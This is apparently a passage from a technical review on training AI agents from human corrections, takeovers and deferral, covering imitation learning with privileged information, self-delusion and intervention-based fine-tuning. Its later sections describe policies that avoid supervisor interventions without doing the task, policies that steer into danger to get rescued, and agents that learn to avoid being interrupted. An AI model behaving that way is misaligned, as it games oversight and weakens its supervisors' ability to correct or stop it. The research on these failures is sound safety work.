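How well a robot performs also affects what a lack of correction indicates. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that would have succeeded alone in either 25 or 75 percent of trials. People more often withheld needed corrections from the worse robot and made needless ones to the better robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust the better robot more. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan, so some of those with the worse robot may have given up on teaching it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a lack of correction is least reliable as a sign of good behavior early in training, when the policy is weak and a method like EIL would collect its first labels.

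An attentive expert may also not intervene because nothing looks wrong yet. Some of Guo and colleagues' users realised they had a preference, such as for a brand of toothpaste, only when the agent acted against it. In the version of the shop repair where the agent deletes genuine payments on turn 5, the script may report only that it has finished. The engineer then has no reason to step in, so EIL with a four-turn window would record the deletion as good enough. LfDI's longer window would include turn 5, but its grades measure how late the engineer reacted to errors they know about. The deletion stays mislabelled until somebody traces the missing payments to the script.

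## When the expert knows something the policy cannot see

The engineer who repairs the online shop may remember that a colleague changed the payment queue last week, and so open the queue on turn 1. The record shows the action but not the reason for it. Researchers use the term *privileged information* for knowledge that the expert has but the policy will not have when it works alone. Fine-tuning on these records trains the policy to act as if it had the information too.

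### Two buttons

Suppose that each run has one right button, equally likely to be A or B. An expert knows which one and presses it 90 percent of the time. A developer trains a policy on many of the expert's runs until it reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly.

On the first turn the policy presses each button with probability 0.5. Say it presses A. In the expert's runs that begin with A, A is the right button 90 percent of the time, so the expert's next press is A with probability

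$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

The policy therefore presses A again with probability 0.82, and after a second A the probability rises to 0.89. But it chose A at random and has learned nothing about the buttons, so the correct probability is still 0.5.

Feedback may not help. Suppose pressing the right button turns a light green 75 percent of the time, pressing the wrong one turns it green 25 percent of the time, and the light otherwise turns red. The table shows a policy that presses A twice and gets a red light both times.

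| Event | Probability that A is right, if the presses count as evidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy presses A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Red light | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Policy presses A | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Red light | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Each press of A multiplies the policy's implicit odds on A by 9, and each red light divides them by only 3, so each failed attempt triples the odds on the wrong button.

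### Actions that are evidence and actions that are not

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, traced this error to a confusion between two kinds of action. Let $\theta$ be the hidden information, $a$ an action and $o$ the observation that follows. If the expert chose the action, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

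The middle factor belongs there because the expert's choice depends on $\theta$. If the policy chose the action without knowing $\theta$, the choice is no evidence about it, and the factor has to go:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

In the theory of causation, the notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that somebody set from outside, cutting its usual link to its causes. A policy can still learn from the consequences of its own action, but not from the fact that it took the action. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating that fact as evidence a *self-delusion*.

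A simulation with five levers illustrates this. One lever paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The simulated expert pulled the best lever 60 percent of the time. When an imitator counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs. In one of those two, it pulled the same lever 19 times out of 20, although that lever paid out only five times. When the imitator ignored its own pulls and used only the payouts, it found the best lever in all three runs.

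When a history includes a takeover, the correct rule keeps the middle factor for the expert's actions and drops it for the policy's. Suppose the policy presses A, and the expert then takes over and presses B. The probability that B is right should now be 0.9. If the policy treats both presses as equal evidence, they cancel out and leave the probability at 0.5.

To apply the rule, the policy needs a record of who chose each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action by the policy and the same action by somebody else as two different symbols. A developer could do this by adding a written note to the agent's history at each change of control. A loss mask cannot serve as the note, because it is not part of the model's input.

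### Why expert labels help and masks do not

Masking the policy's actions can keep it from learning to repeat its own mistakes, but pure expert data contains no policy actions to mask. The developer could instead mask the expert's first press, so that the policy trains only on the second. The first press would still be in the context, though, and the second would still be A in 82 percent of the runs that began with A.

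The remedy is to let the policy act and ask the expert what they would do next, as DAgger does. The table compares the two kinds of data for 1,000 runs without a light.

| | Expert's own runs | Policy's runs with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that begin with A | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, A is the right button | 450 | 250 |
| Expert's choice on turn 2 is A | 410 | 250 |
| Probability of A that the policy learns | 0.82 | 0.50 |

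In the policy's own runs, the first press is unrelated to the right button, so the expert's labels are unrelated to the first press too. Training with ordinary log loss then gives the correct probability, without anyone having to work out what the hidden information was.

The usual reason to use DAgger is covariate shift, which matters less as the policy gets better at imitating the expert. Self-delusion is a separate problem. The expert in the example sometimes presses the wrong button, so the expert's runs contain every possible sequence of presses, yet self-delusion still occurs. A larger model or more of the same data would only bring the learned probability closer to 0.82.

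The same arithmetic suggests that takeovers only partly solve the problem. Suppose the policy presses A and the expert then takes over for two turns. The expert's first press is B half the time, as it should be, but if it is B, the second is B with probability 0.82. A policy trained on both turns, with no record of who acted, will guess as it should only on its second turn and then stick with whatever it pressed there. In the bug repair, only the label on turn 13 follows a history that the agent produced by itself, because by turn 14 the history includes a choice that may reflect what the engineer knew.

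Ortega and colleagues left open how to avoid self-delusion with only recordings of an expert, and warned that a model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that further training on the model's own outputs can fix the problem without an expert. Both claims could be right, because training the model on what followed its actions would teach it that its first press predicts nothing, while training it to repeat those actions would entrench the habit.

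### Sticking with the first choice

Before they had this explanation, roboticists had noticed that self-driving cars trained by imitation tended to keep steering, braking or accelerating as they had a moment earlier, which researchers call *latching*. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) worked out when latching happens. In a version of the five-lever problem, they varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong, and ran each learner for 2,000 steps.

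A learner that discounted its own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Plain imitation matched the expert in some settings and failed badly in others, with a sharp boundary between them. In the two-button example, plain imitation would recover if the light were right 95 percent of the time, because a red light would then divide the odds on A by 19, outweighing the factor of 9 from the press. It would also recover with a less reliable expert. If the expert pressed the right button only 60 percent of the time, a press would multiply the odds by just 1.5 and even the poor light would correct the policy, so training on a more accurate expert can make latching worse.

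They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. In one task, the learner saw whether it was running too fast or too slow. A learner needs some memory to infer the target speed from such signals, yet giving it the last five steps of history sharply lowered its performance with plain imitation, but not with DAgger.

Neither study tested software agents, so it is uncertain how much this matters for them. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when the observations reveal most of the hidden information, and an agent that reads code and runs tests gets far better evidence than a flickering light. Still, self-delusion could account for part of a long search in the wrong file. An expert who opens the checkout code usually has a reason to, so an agent trained on the expert's runs may treat its own decision to open that code as evidence that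 such a reason exists.

Even correct labels can fail to teach a policy to seek information the expert already has. Suppose the policy must choose between two buttons, and a third button reveals which one is right. The expert already knows, so it never presses the third button, and a policy trained on its labels never learns to press it and has to guess. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*, and shows that the student learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over the information only the teacher has. Its method combines imitation with reinforcement learning and adjusts the balance during training, so that the policy can learn from reward what the expert never demonstrates.

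### Teachers who must not give away the answer

Privileged information also makes the expert a better teacher. An expert who knows where the bug is can correct an agent from almost any state. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) tried to keep this benefit without the imitation gap. Their method, LEAP, follows DAgger's loop, but the teacher sees the hidden information and corrects only failed attempts. The teacher also reads the student's reasoning and writes better reasoning along with a better action.

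The teacher's instructions forbid it to reveal the hidden information. In one household task, the student searched drawer after drawer for a phone that was in a desk. The teacher knew where the phone was but wrote only that phones are often found in desks, so trying desks first is more efficient. The student could apply that advice in a new house.

The teacher was GPT-4o, and the students were Llama 3 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. The household scores are for unfamiliar tasks, and the shopping scores combine four measures of whether the agent chose the right product.

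| Benchmark | Student | After demonstrations | Best after corrections | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode (command line) | 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| InterCode (command line) | 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The paper's title slightly overstates the results. The last column shows GPT-4o working without the hidden information, so the students outperformed their teacher only when it lacked what it had while teaching them. In the household tasks, that information included the best actions. In the command-line tasks, the larger student only matched GPT-4o.

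The household gains seem to come mostly from the hidden information rather than from GPT-4o's greater ability. When the 8-billion-parameter model acted as its own teacher with access to that information, it also reached 91.8 percent after two rounds. The training method also mattered. On familiar household tasks, one round of SFT raised success from 68.6 to 96.4 percent, while DPO, which trains a model to prefer the corrected response to its original one, reached only 74.3 percent.

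### How much the teacher should use

Choudhury and Sodhi call advice *realizable* if the student could have arrived at it from its own history. Their guarantee for the best policy found in $N$ rounds is

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\ge\frac{J(\pi^E)}{T}-H\,(\epsilon+\gamma_N).$$

Here $J$ is total reward over $T$ turns, and $\pi^E$ is the teacher with its hidden information. $H$ is the most that one action can change the teacher's expected total reward, and $\gamma_N$ is a training error that shrinks with more rounds. The *realizability gap* $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best possible student. More hidden information raises the teacher's reward but also widens the gap.

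For the two buttons without a light, the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the best student's are 0.5 and 0.5, so $\epsilon=0.4+0.4=0.8$. With a reward of 1 for each right press, the teacher averages 0.9 per turn and $H$ is 0.9. The bound on the student's average reward is then at least $0.9-0.9\times0.8=0.18$, but guessing earns 0.5, so the bound is a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size.

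To measure the trade-off, the researchers wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, each encouraging more use of the hidden information than the last, and ran one round of LEAP with each. Students of the most cautious teacher succeeded in 73.1 percent of household tasks, and students of the middle one in 91 percent. Students of the least restrained teacher succeeded in only 5.2 percent, compared with 65.7 percent before any corrections. That teacher chose the right actions but justified them by stating where the object was, so its students presumably learned to assert locations they could not know.

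*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies a similar restraint through training instead of instructions. One model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher earns reward for success while staying close to what the student would do.

### Confidence copied from a teacher who has seen the solution

Sometimes the expert's privileged information affects the style of its work even when every step is correct. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems with and without the solution in view, then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers from one condition or the other.

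| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

When the model could see the solution, it rarely wrote words such as "wait" or "maybe". In a separate sample of 100 problems, the average number of such words per answer fell from about 183 to 9. Kim and colleagues conclude that the student copied confidence it had no basis for and lost the habit of checking itself. But the answers in the last row were also much shorter, about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing out less reasoning.

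He, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that answer length matters a great deal. When they trained a small model towards a copy of itself that could see the solution, its answers shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 percent. Training it away from that copy made its answers longer and raised accuracy to about 40 percent, even when the copy saw the solution to an unrelated problem. All the models had their built-in thinking mode switched off, so part of the gain may come from long reasoning they could already do.

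Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, asked where such a teacher is most useful. They cut off a student's attempts partway and had either the student or a copy of it that was given the solution finish them. When the original attempt had failed, the copy reached the right answer 77 percent of the time and the student 37 percent. When it had succeeded, the copy did so 99 percent of the time and the student 95 percent. The teacher's advantage was therefore largest where it depended on information the student would never see. Training only on the student's successful attempts improved the largest model by about 3 points more than the usual method, which had hardly improved it at all.

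This complicates learning from takeovers, which happen mostly in failing runs. Whether turn 13 is a good training example depends on why the engineer opened the payment queue. A better policy could do the same if the engineer reasoned from the bug report and the code, but not if the engineer remembered last week's change. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, makes the same distinction, calling privileged information safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives and harmful when the student has to presuppose it.

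### Training on facts the model lacks

A missing fact in the model's memory raises the same problem as a missing fact in the history. Researchers have long suspected that SFT on answers a model doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by whether a model ever answered them correctly before fine-tuning. The model learned unknown answers much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number learned. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56 percent of the questions outside the training set that it had reliably answered before. With early stopping, it still answered 96 percent correctly.

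These results show that the model lost accuracy, but not that it learned to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, where the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. It had learned to guess blindly, using the average of the training answers it couldn't work out, just as the policy with two buttons learns to press each half the time.

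Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, dispute that learned guessing explains the loss of known facts. They reproduced a drop of about 15 percentage points, then taught a model invented facts about places. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million facts about places with realistic names, but by at most 4 when the names were random codes. A general habit of guessing should have done equal damage either way, so the main cause appears to be interference between similar facts. This is convincing for questions the model could once answer. Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could never answer, and learned guessing remains the better explanation there.

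### Deferring when the information cannot be inferred

Kang and colleagues also found a way to get the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. When they labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of these labels on random questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity. For the model to learn when to say "I don't know", the labels have to be on examples it cannot work out.

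An agent with an expert on call can defer instead of abstaining. With two buttons and no light, no training method can raise the policy's success rate above 50 percent, while the expert's is 90 percent. Under the rule for single decisions, the policy should defer whenever a query is less of a burden than 0.4 errors. A query is worth more in a longer run, because the expert's press is evidence of which button is right. If the policy defers once and then keeps pressing the expert's button, it can expect nine right presses out of ten instead of five, so that one query is worth making if it is no more of a burden than four errors. If the missing information is a single fact, such as last week's change, a clarifying question may be enough.

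A self-deluded policy may never ask the expert for help. If no expert is available on the first turn and the policy presses A, its implicit probability that A is right jumps to 0.9, although the policy is still guessing. A gate that asks for help below 0.8 will then not ask. A confidence-based gate therefore needs a policy that does not treat its own actions as evidence.

For the bug repair, the developer could ask the engineer whether anything in the history pointed to the payment queue. If so, the engineer's action is a good target for turn 13. If not, a better target may be to hand over or ask about recent changes. None of these studies tested this kind of relabelling on takeovers, and it depends on engineers correctly remembering why they looked where they did.

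## How a policy behaves after training on interventions

After training the repair agent on many takeovers, the developer has to score it without the engineer to learn how well it works alone. A good training record can be misleading. The engineer may be stepping in less often only because the agent no longer attempts anything risky, or most repairs may succeed because the engineer still does the hard part. Researchers have studied five possible effects of such training, using very different kinds of evidence.

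| Possible effect | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|
| The policy avoids interventions without doing the task | Simulated robots and vehicles |
| The policy relies on being rescued | Driving simulators |
| The policy loses skill on cases the expert handles | Language models, with small differences |
| Later training changes how often the policy defers | Language models, for reinforcement learning; for further SFT, the argument is theoretical |
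| The policy learns to avoid being interrupted | Mostly theory, with one example from a simulation |

### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

The simplest way to learn from interventions is to treat each one as a penalty. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy a reward of −1 for the action just before an intervention and 0 for every other action, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs no other measure of success, and the policy doesn't have to imitate what the expert does after stepping in. However, the method assumes that experts are more likely to step in after bad actions.

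In the bug repair, the edit on turn 12 gets the −1. Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, so with a discount of 0.95 per turn, the first action has a value of $-0.95^{11}$, or −0.57. The penalty therefore also lowers the value of turn 1, and the developer doesn't have to choose a window as in EIL. But the agent also scores better when the intervention comes later. If it wasted time less visibly and the engineer stepped in on turn 30, the first action would have a value of −0.24, although the bug would be no closer to repair.

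Luo and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts who could be poor at a task but good at judging it. A separate value function compared the expert's action with the policy's, and the expert usually stepped in when its action was better by more than a set margin. A score of 100 in the table means performance equal to that of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
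|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

An expert who scored 20 at walking could thus train a policy that scored 103, because the timing of the interventions conveyed information from the value function. This setup favours RLIF, since few people who do a task so badly could judge it so well. The policy did worse when the researchers used a less accurate value function. A test with a real robot arm and a human operator is more reassuring. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth 95 percent of the time after seven rounds.

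The RLIF paper proves a bound on the gap between the final policy and the best possible one. Apart from an error term, the bound depends on the better of two policies: the one the expert follows and the one the expert uses as a standard for judging. If the best possible score is 100, the expert scores 40 and the standard scores 95, the bound is 5 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger, ignoring error terms. The proof assumes that the expert applies the standard in every situation, but a real supervisor may be strict only when something looks dangerous.

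Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out what happens with a less thorough supervisor. They describe a policy by how it spends its time. Let $d(h,a)$ be the share of time, discounted for delay, that the policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $h$, and let $\phi(h,a)$ be the probability that the expert then intervenes. The policy's intervention rate is

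$$I(d)=\sum_{h,a}d(h,a)\,\phi(h,a).$$

The possible values of $d$ form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. The intervention rate is linear in $d$, so it is lowest either at a single corner of the polytope or along a whole edge or side. If it is lowest at a single corner, avoiding interventions is enough to determine the policy. Otherwise, every policy on that edge or side avoids interventions equally well, whether or not it does the task.

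For example, if an engineer steps in after every action they would not have taken, only one policy avoids interventions. If a second engineer steps in only when the agent opens the live payment records, many policies do, including one that repairs the bug and one that reads log files until its time runs out. Pronovost and colleagues call a supervisor *informative* if the policies that avoid interventions differ little in how well they do the task. The second engineer is as uninformative as possible, because the policies that avoid their interventions range from a complete repair to no repair.

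In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF avoided interventions by staying away from the ground instead of landing.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one fine-tuned on demonstrations, and penalises departures from it:

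$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-\phi(h_t,a_t)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto\pi_0(a\mid h)\,e^{-\phi(h,a)/\omega}.$$

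Suppose the prior policy opens the live records with probability 0.5, repairs the payment queue with probability 0.4 and does nothing with probability 0.1, and the engineer intervenes only in the first case. With $\omega=0.2$, the new probabilities are 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. The policy now rarely opens the live records, and it is still four times as likely to repair the queue as to do nothing. RLIF uses a form of reinforcement learning that favours random choice among equally good actions, which corresponds to a prior that gives every action the same probability. A policy trained with RLIF would repair the queue and do nothing about equally often.

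The researchers compared the methods on the moon landing with several kinds of simulated supervisor. They scored the policies without the supervisor.

| Supervisor | RLIF: landed | RIFT: landed |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops about 98% of good runs | 43% | 78% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

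RIFT's resistance to late reactions is encouraging because delays hurt HG-DAgger and EIL so much. But its success depends on what the prior policy has already learned. When Pronovost and colleagues used a prior that had learned only to avoid interventions and landed nearly half the time, RIFT hardly changed that rate. With a supervisor that watched only the craft's horizontal motion, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground because no intervention discouraged it. The paper's guarantee of improvement also covers only the intervention rate, so it would hold even for an agent that triggers fewer interventions but also repairs fewer bugs.

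All these experiments used simulated supervisors. Developers often fine-tune language models with a similar penalty for moving away from the original model, so RIFT should be easy to adapt to a software agent, but the paper doesn't test one.

### Dependence on rescue

A policy can also learn to cause interventions. Suppose a car reaches its destination 70 percent of the time when it drives alone. If it steers for the edge of the road, an expert takes over and reaches the destination 98 percent of the time. Training that credits the policy with the result, whoever was driving, will favour steering for the edge. Without the expert, a car that does this will leave the road every time. Driving alone becomes the better choice if the penalty for each takeover is more than 0.28 of the reward for arriving.

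Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, found this behaviour in a driving simulator. Their expert was a trained policy that took over whenever it considered the car's action too improbable. To discourage reliance on it, they limited the expected number of interventions per run to $C$:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\lambda\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t g_t-C\Big)\Big]$$

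The reward $r_t$ is for progress, and $g_t$ is 1 when the expert is in control. The penalty $\lambda$ rises while interventions exceed the limit and falls while they are below it.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used a human expert and no reward for driving. Their system learns to value the human's action above the one it replaced, then carries these values back to earlier steps. These values describe the car and the human as a team, so a policy that maximises them can still rely on rescue. The researchers therefore add a penalty at the first step of each takeover:

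$$\text{penalty}=1-\cos(\hat a_t,a^*_t)$$

The two actions are vectors of steering and acceleration, and their cosine is 1 if they point the same way. The penalty applies only to the first step because the policy's action led to the takeover there, whereas the human chose the later actions.

Both studies then tested the cars on new roads without the expert.

| Expert in training | Version | Reached the destination alone |
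|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | Full method | 85% |
| Trained policy | No limit on interventions | 0% |
| Trained policy | No reward for driving, limit kept | 79% |
| Human | Full method | 83% |
| Human | No penalty for takeovers | 0% |
| Human | Fixed penalty of 1 for each takeover | 0% |
| Human | Fewer but longer takeovers | 40% |

In both versions without a limit or penalty, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. Peng and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, which makes this the best-supported example of dependence. Li and colleagues ran each weaker version of their method only once, with one person, so chance may have had a large effect on the 40 percent figure in particular.

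With a fixed penalty, the car never left its starting point, which is another case of avoiding interventions without doing the task. Li and colleagues suggest that people react late, so the penalty can fall on an action that was already correcting the mistake. The cosine reduces the penalty if the car's action resembles the human's, but it does not account for strength, so a car that brakes gently when the human would brake hard gets no penalty. A penalty at the first step is also the same for a takeover of 200 steps as for one of five, so it does little to discourage long rescues.

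The car with no reward for driving still reached its destination 79 percent of the time, much better than one might expect from the moon-landing result, probably because its expert was very informative. The expert objected to any action it would rarely have taken itself, so a car could hardly avoid interventions by standing still.

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, give a theoretical reason why results with an expert can mislead. Let $d_{\text{mix}}$ describe how often the car and the human together reach each situation, and $d_\pi$ how often the car does so alone. Then

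$$\|d_{\text{mix}}-d_\pi\|_1\le\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average disagreement between the human and the policy, and $\beta$ is the share of that disagreement on steps when the human is in control. Fewer takeovers should therefore make training more like driving alone. The bound is very loose, though. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $D=0.5$, $\beta$ has to fall below about 4 percent before the bound rules anything out.

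A low takeover rate does not by itself show that a policy has become independent. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports that after 20,000 steps of training, its car needed the human for about 20 percent of steps, compared with 30 percent for the method of Li and colleagues. This means less work for the human, but a car that barely moved might need even less help.

### Practice without help

Heavy assistance can also prevent a policy from practising and hide that it no longer needs help. If a helper outperforms the policy early on, a gate may keep choosing the helper and never get evidence that the policy has improved. Selective feedback creates the reverse problem, where a system stops asking the expert and so gets no information about its own errors.

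Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, address this with regular stretches of unassisted control. Their robot arm has two automated helpers, one that steers it back to a demonstrated path and one that follows a programmed plan. A scheduler chooses between the helpers and the learned policy, but must choose the policy during the unassisted stretches. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. The unassisted stretches get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a safety failure.

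In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent during training, while its success rate when acting alone rose from zero to 88 percent. Here the gate gave the policy more control as the policy became able to use it. But every version with a scheduler included the probes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probes contributed. A scheduler that chose at random with fixed probabilities still produced a policy with 75 percent success.

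The solo policy may also copy the style of the rescues. Li and colleagues found that their cars drove slowly and often gave way at intersections, because the human usually braked to get the car out of danger. Similarly, an agent trained on an engineer's emergency repairs might become cautious even with simple bugs, although nobody appears to have measured this in software agents.

### Less skill on the expert's cases

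Some deferral objectives, by design, train the model less on cases the expert handles well. Examples are a low $\alpha$ in a classifier and Co-LLM's small gradients for tokens its assistant predicts well. This does little harm while the expert is present, but whether it is worthwhile overall depends on how often the expert is available.

Let $S_{\text{help}}$ be the system's score with the expert, $S_{\text{alone}}$ its score with the expert blocked, and $S_{\text{plain}}$ the score of a similar model trained without an expert. If the expert is available for a share $q$ of cases, deferral training gives the better average result when

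$$q>\frac{S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{alone}}}{S_{\text{help}}-S_{\text{alone}}}.$$

The published scores for two language-model systems, Co-LLM and RelayLLM, give the following thresholds.

| System and test | Score alone, compared with plain training | Availability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Co-LLM, school mathematics | −1.5 points | 13% |
| Co-LLM, competition mathematics | −1.2 points | 14% |
| Co-LLM, biomedical questions | −0.8 points | 19% |
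| Co-LLM, general instructions | +1.3 points | None |
| RelayLLM, four easier mathematics tests | +0.8 points | None |
| RelayLLM, two hardest mathematics tests | −1.3 points | 42% |

The losses are small and some may be chance, so the thresholds are rough. Based on them, deferral training still seems to be usually a good choice if the expert is available at least half the time. The hardest tests are the exception, because the system needs the most help on them and could do worse after deferral training if the expert is often away. The calculation also assumes that the expert is equally likely to be available for easy and hard cases, which is false if difficult reports tend to arrive after the engineers have gone home.

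Deferral doesn't have to weaken the policy. PyroDash and ThriftyDAgger both train the policy on what the expert does after a hand-over, and both policies became much better at working alone. A developer can therefore let the agent defer a repair and still train it on the engineer's solution. The two-stage setting also avoids weakening the policy, because it trains only the gate and leaves the model's own skill unchanged.

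The developer also has to decide what the agent does when nobody can answer its request to hand over. Blocking the hand-over token is simple but can produce rash behaviour. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to handing over, 0.3 to editing the payment records and 0.1 to stopping. If the developer removes the first option and rescales the rest, the agent edits the records with probability 0.75, although the edit is no safer than before. For irreversible actions, it would be better to treat an unanswered request as an abstention.

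Leaving the request unanswered may also make the agent behave unpredictably if every request in training received a reply, because the training data then has no examples of a request followed by silence. The developer could add such examples, with a safe way to continue as the target.

### Whether the habit of deferring lasts

Developers often train a model again after release, and this can change how often it defers. Suppose the repair agent hands over 60 percent of the time in a certain situation, and the developer then fine-tunes it on ordinary repairs, in which nobody hands over. Since SFT reproduces the frequencies in its data, the best fit for that situation is now to never hand over. If one in ten records of that situation comes from the old data, the best fit is to hand over 6 percent of the time. In situations that the new data don't cover, the loss doesn't determine how often the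 agent hands over, so it might keep doing so or stop.

This argument applies at the exact minimum of the loss, but a short round of fine-tuning may stop well before reaching it. A developer could easily test the argument by measuring the agent's hand-over rate on a fixed set of hard cases before and after each round of training.

There is evidence from language models that reinforcement learning readily changes how often a model defers. PyroDash's finished systems called the larger model on anywhere from 1 to 98 percent of problems, depending on the size of the cost penalty. The final reward therefore influenced how often the model deferred far more than the examples it had started from.

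Once an agent has almost stopped handing over, reinforcement learning may not bring the behavior back. If the agent hands over in one attempt out of 1,000 and makes eight attempts at each bug, only 0.8 percent of bugs will have an attempt that includes a hand-over. For the rest, training has no example of deferral to reward, however useful it would have been. RelayLLM gives a small reward for asking when every attempt fails, which probably helps to prevent this.

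A separate gate with an adjustable threshold is easier to maintain than deferral trained into the model, because the developer can change how often the agent defers without retraining the model. But the gate can become outdated too. If later training makes the agent better at payment bugs, a gate fitted to the old agent will keep calling the engineer for them.

A model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs is harder to predict. Encouragingly, the "I don't know" answers that Kang and colleagues trained became more frequent as questions became less familiar, but those tests covered only single questions. Partway through a long repair, self-delusion may leave an agent too confident to defer, even in a situation it has never seen.

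### Incentives about being interrupted

A supervisor needs to be able to stop an agent without teaching it to resist being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out and nobody meant the interruptions as criticism.

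"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learning method *safely interruptible* if the policy eventually acts as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. In the paper's model, an interruption temporarily replaces the policy's action with another and leaves the task and its rewards unchanged.

Whether a method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of what comes next. Q-learning, a standard method, uses the best action available in the next situation $h'$:

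$$Q(h,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_b Q(h',b)$$

The arrow means that training moves the estimate towards the value on the right. A related method called Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that actually follows:

$$Q(h,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(h',a')$$

Suppose a robot earns 0.7 for sorting boxes indoors. If it goes outside, it earns 1 for finishing, but half the time a person carries it in first and it earns 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, since finishing is the best action available there. Sarsa gives it 0.5, the average of the two outcomes, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if $a'$, the next action in its update, is the action the policy would have chosen without the interruption.

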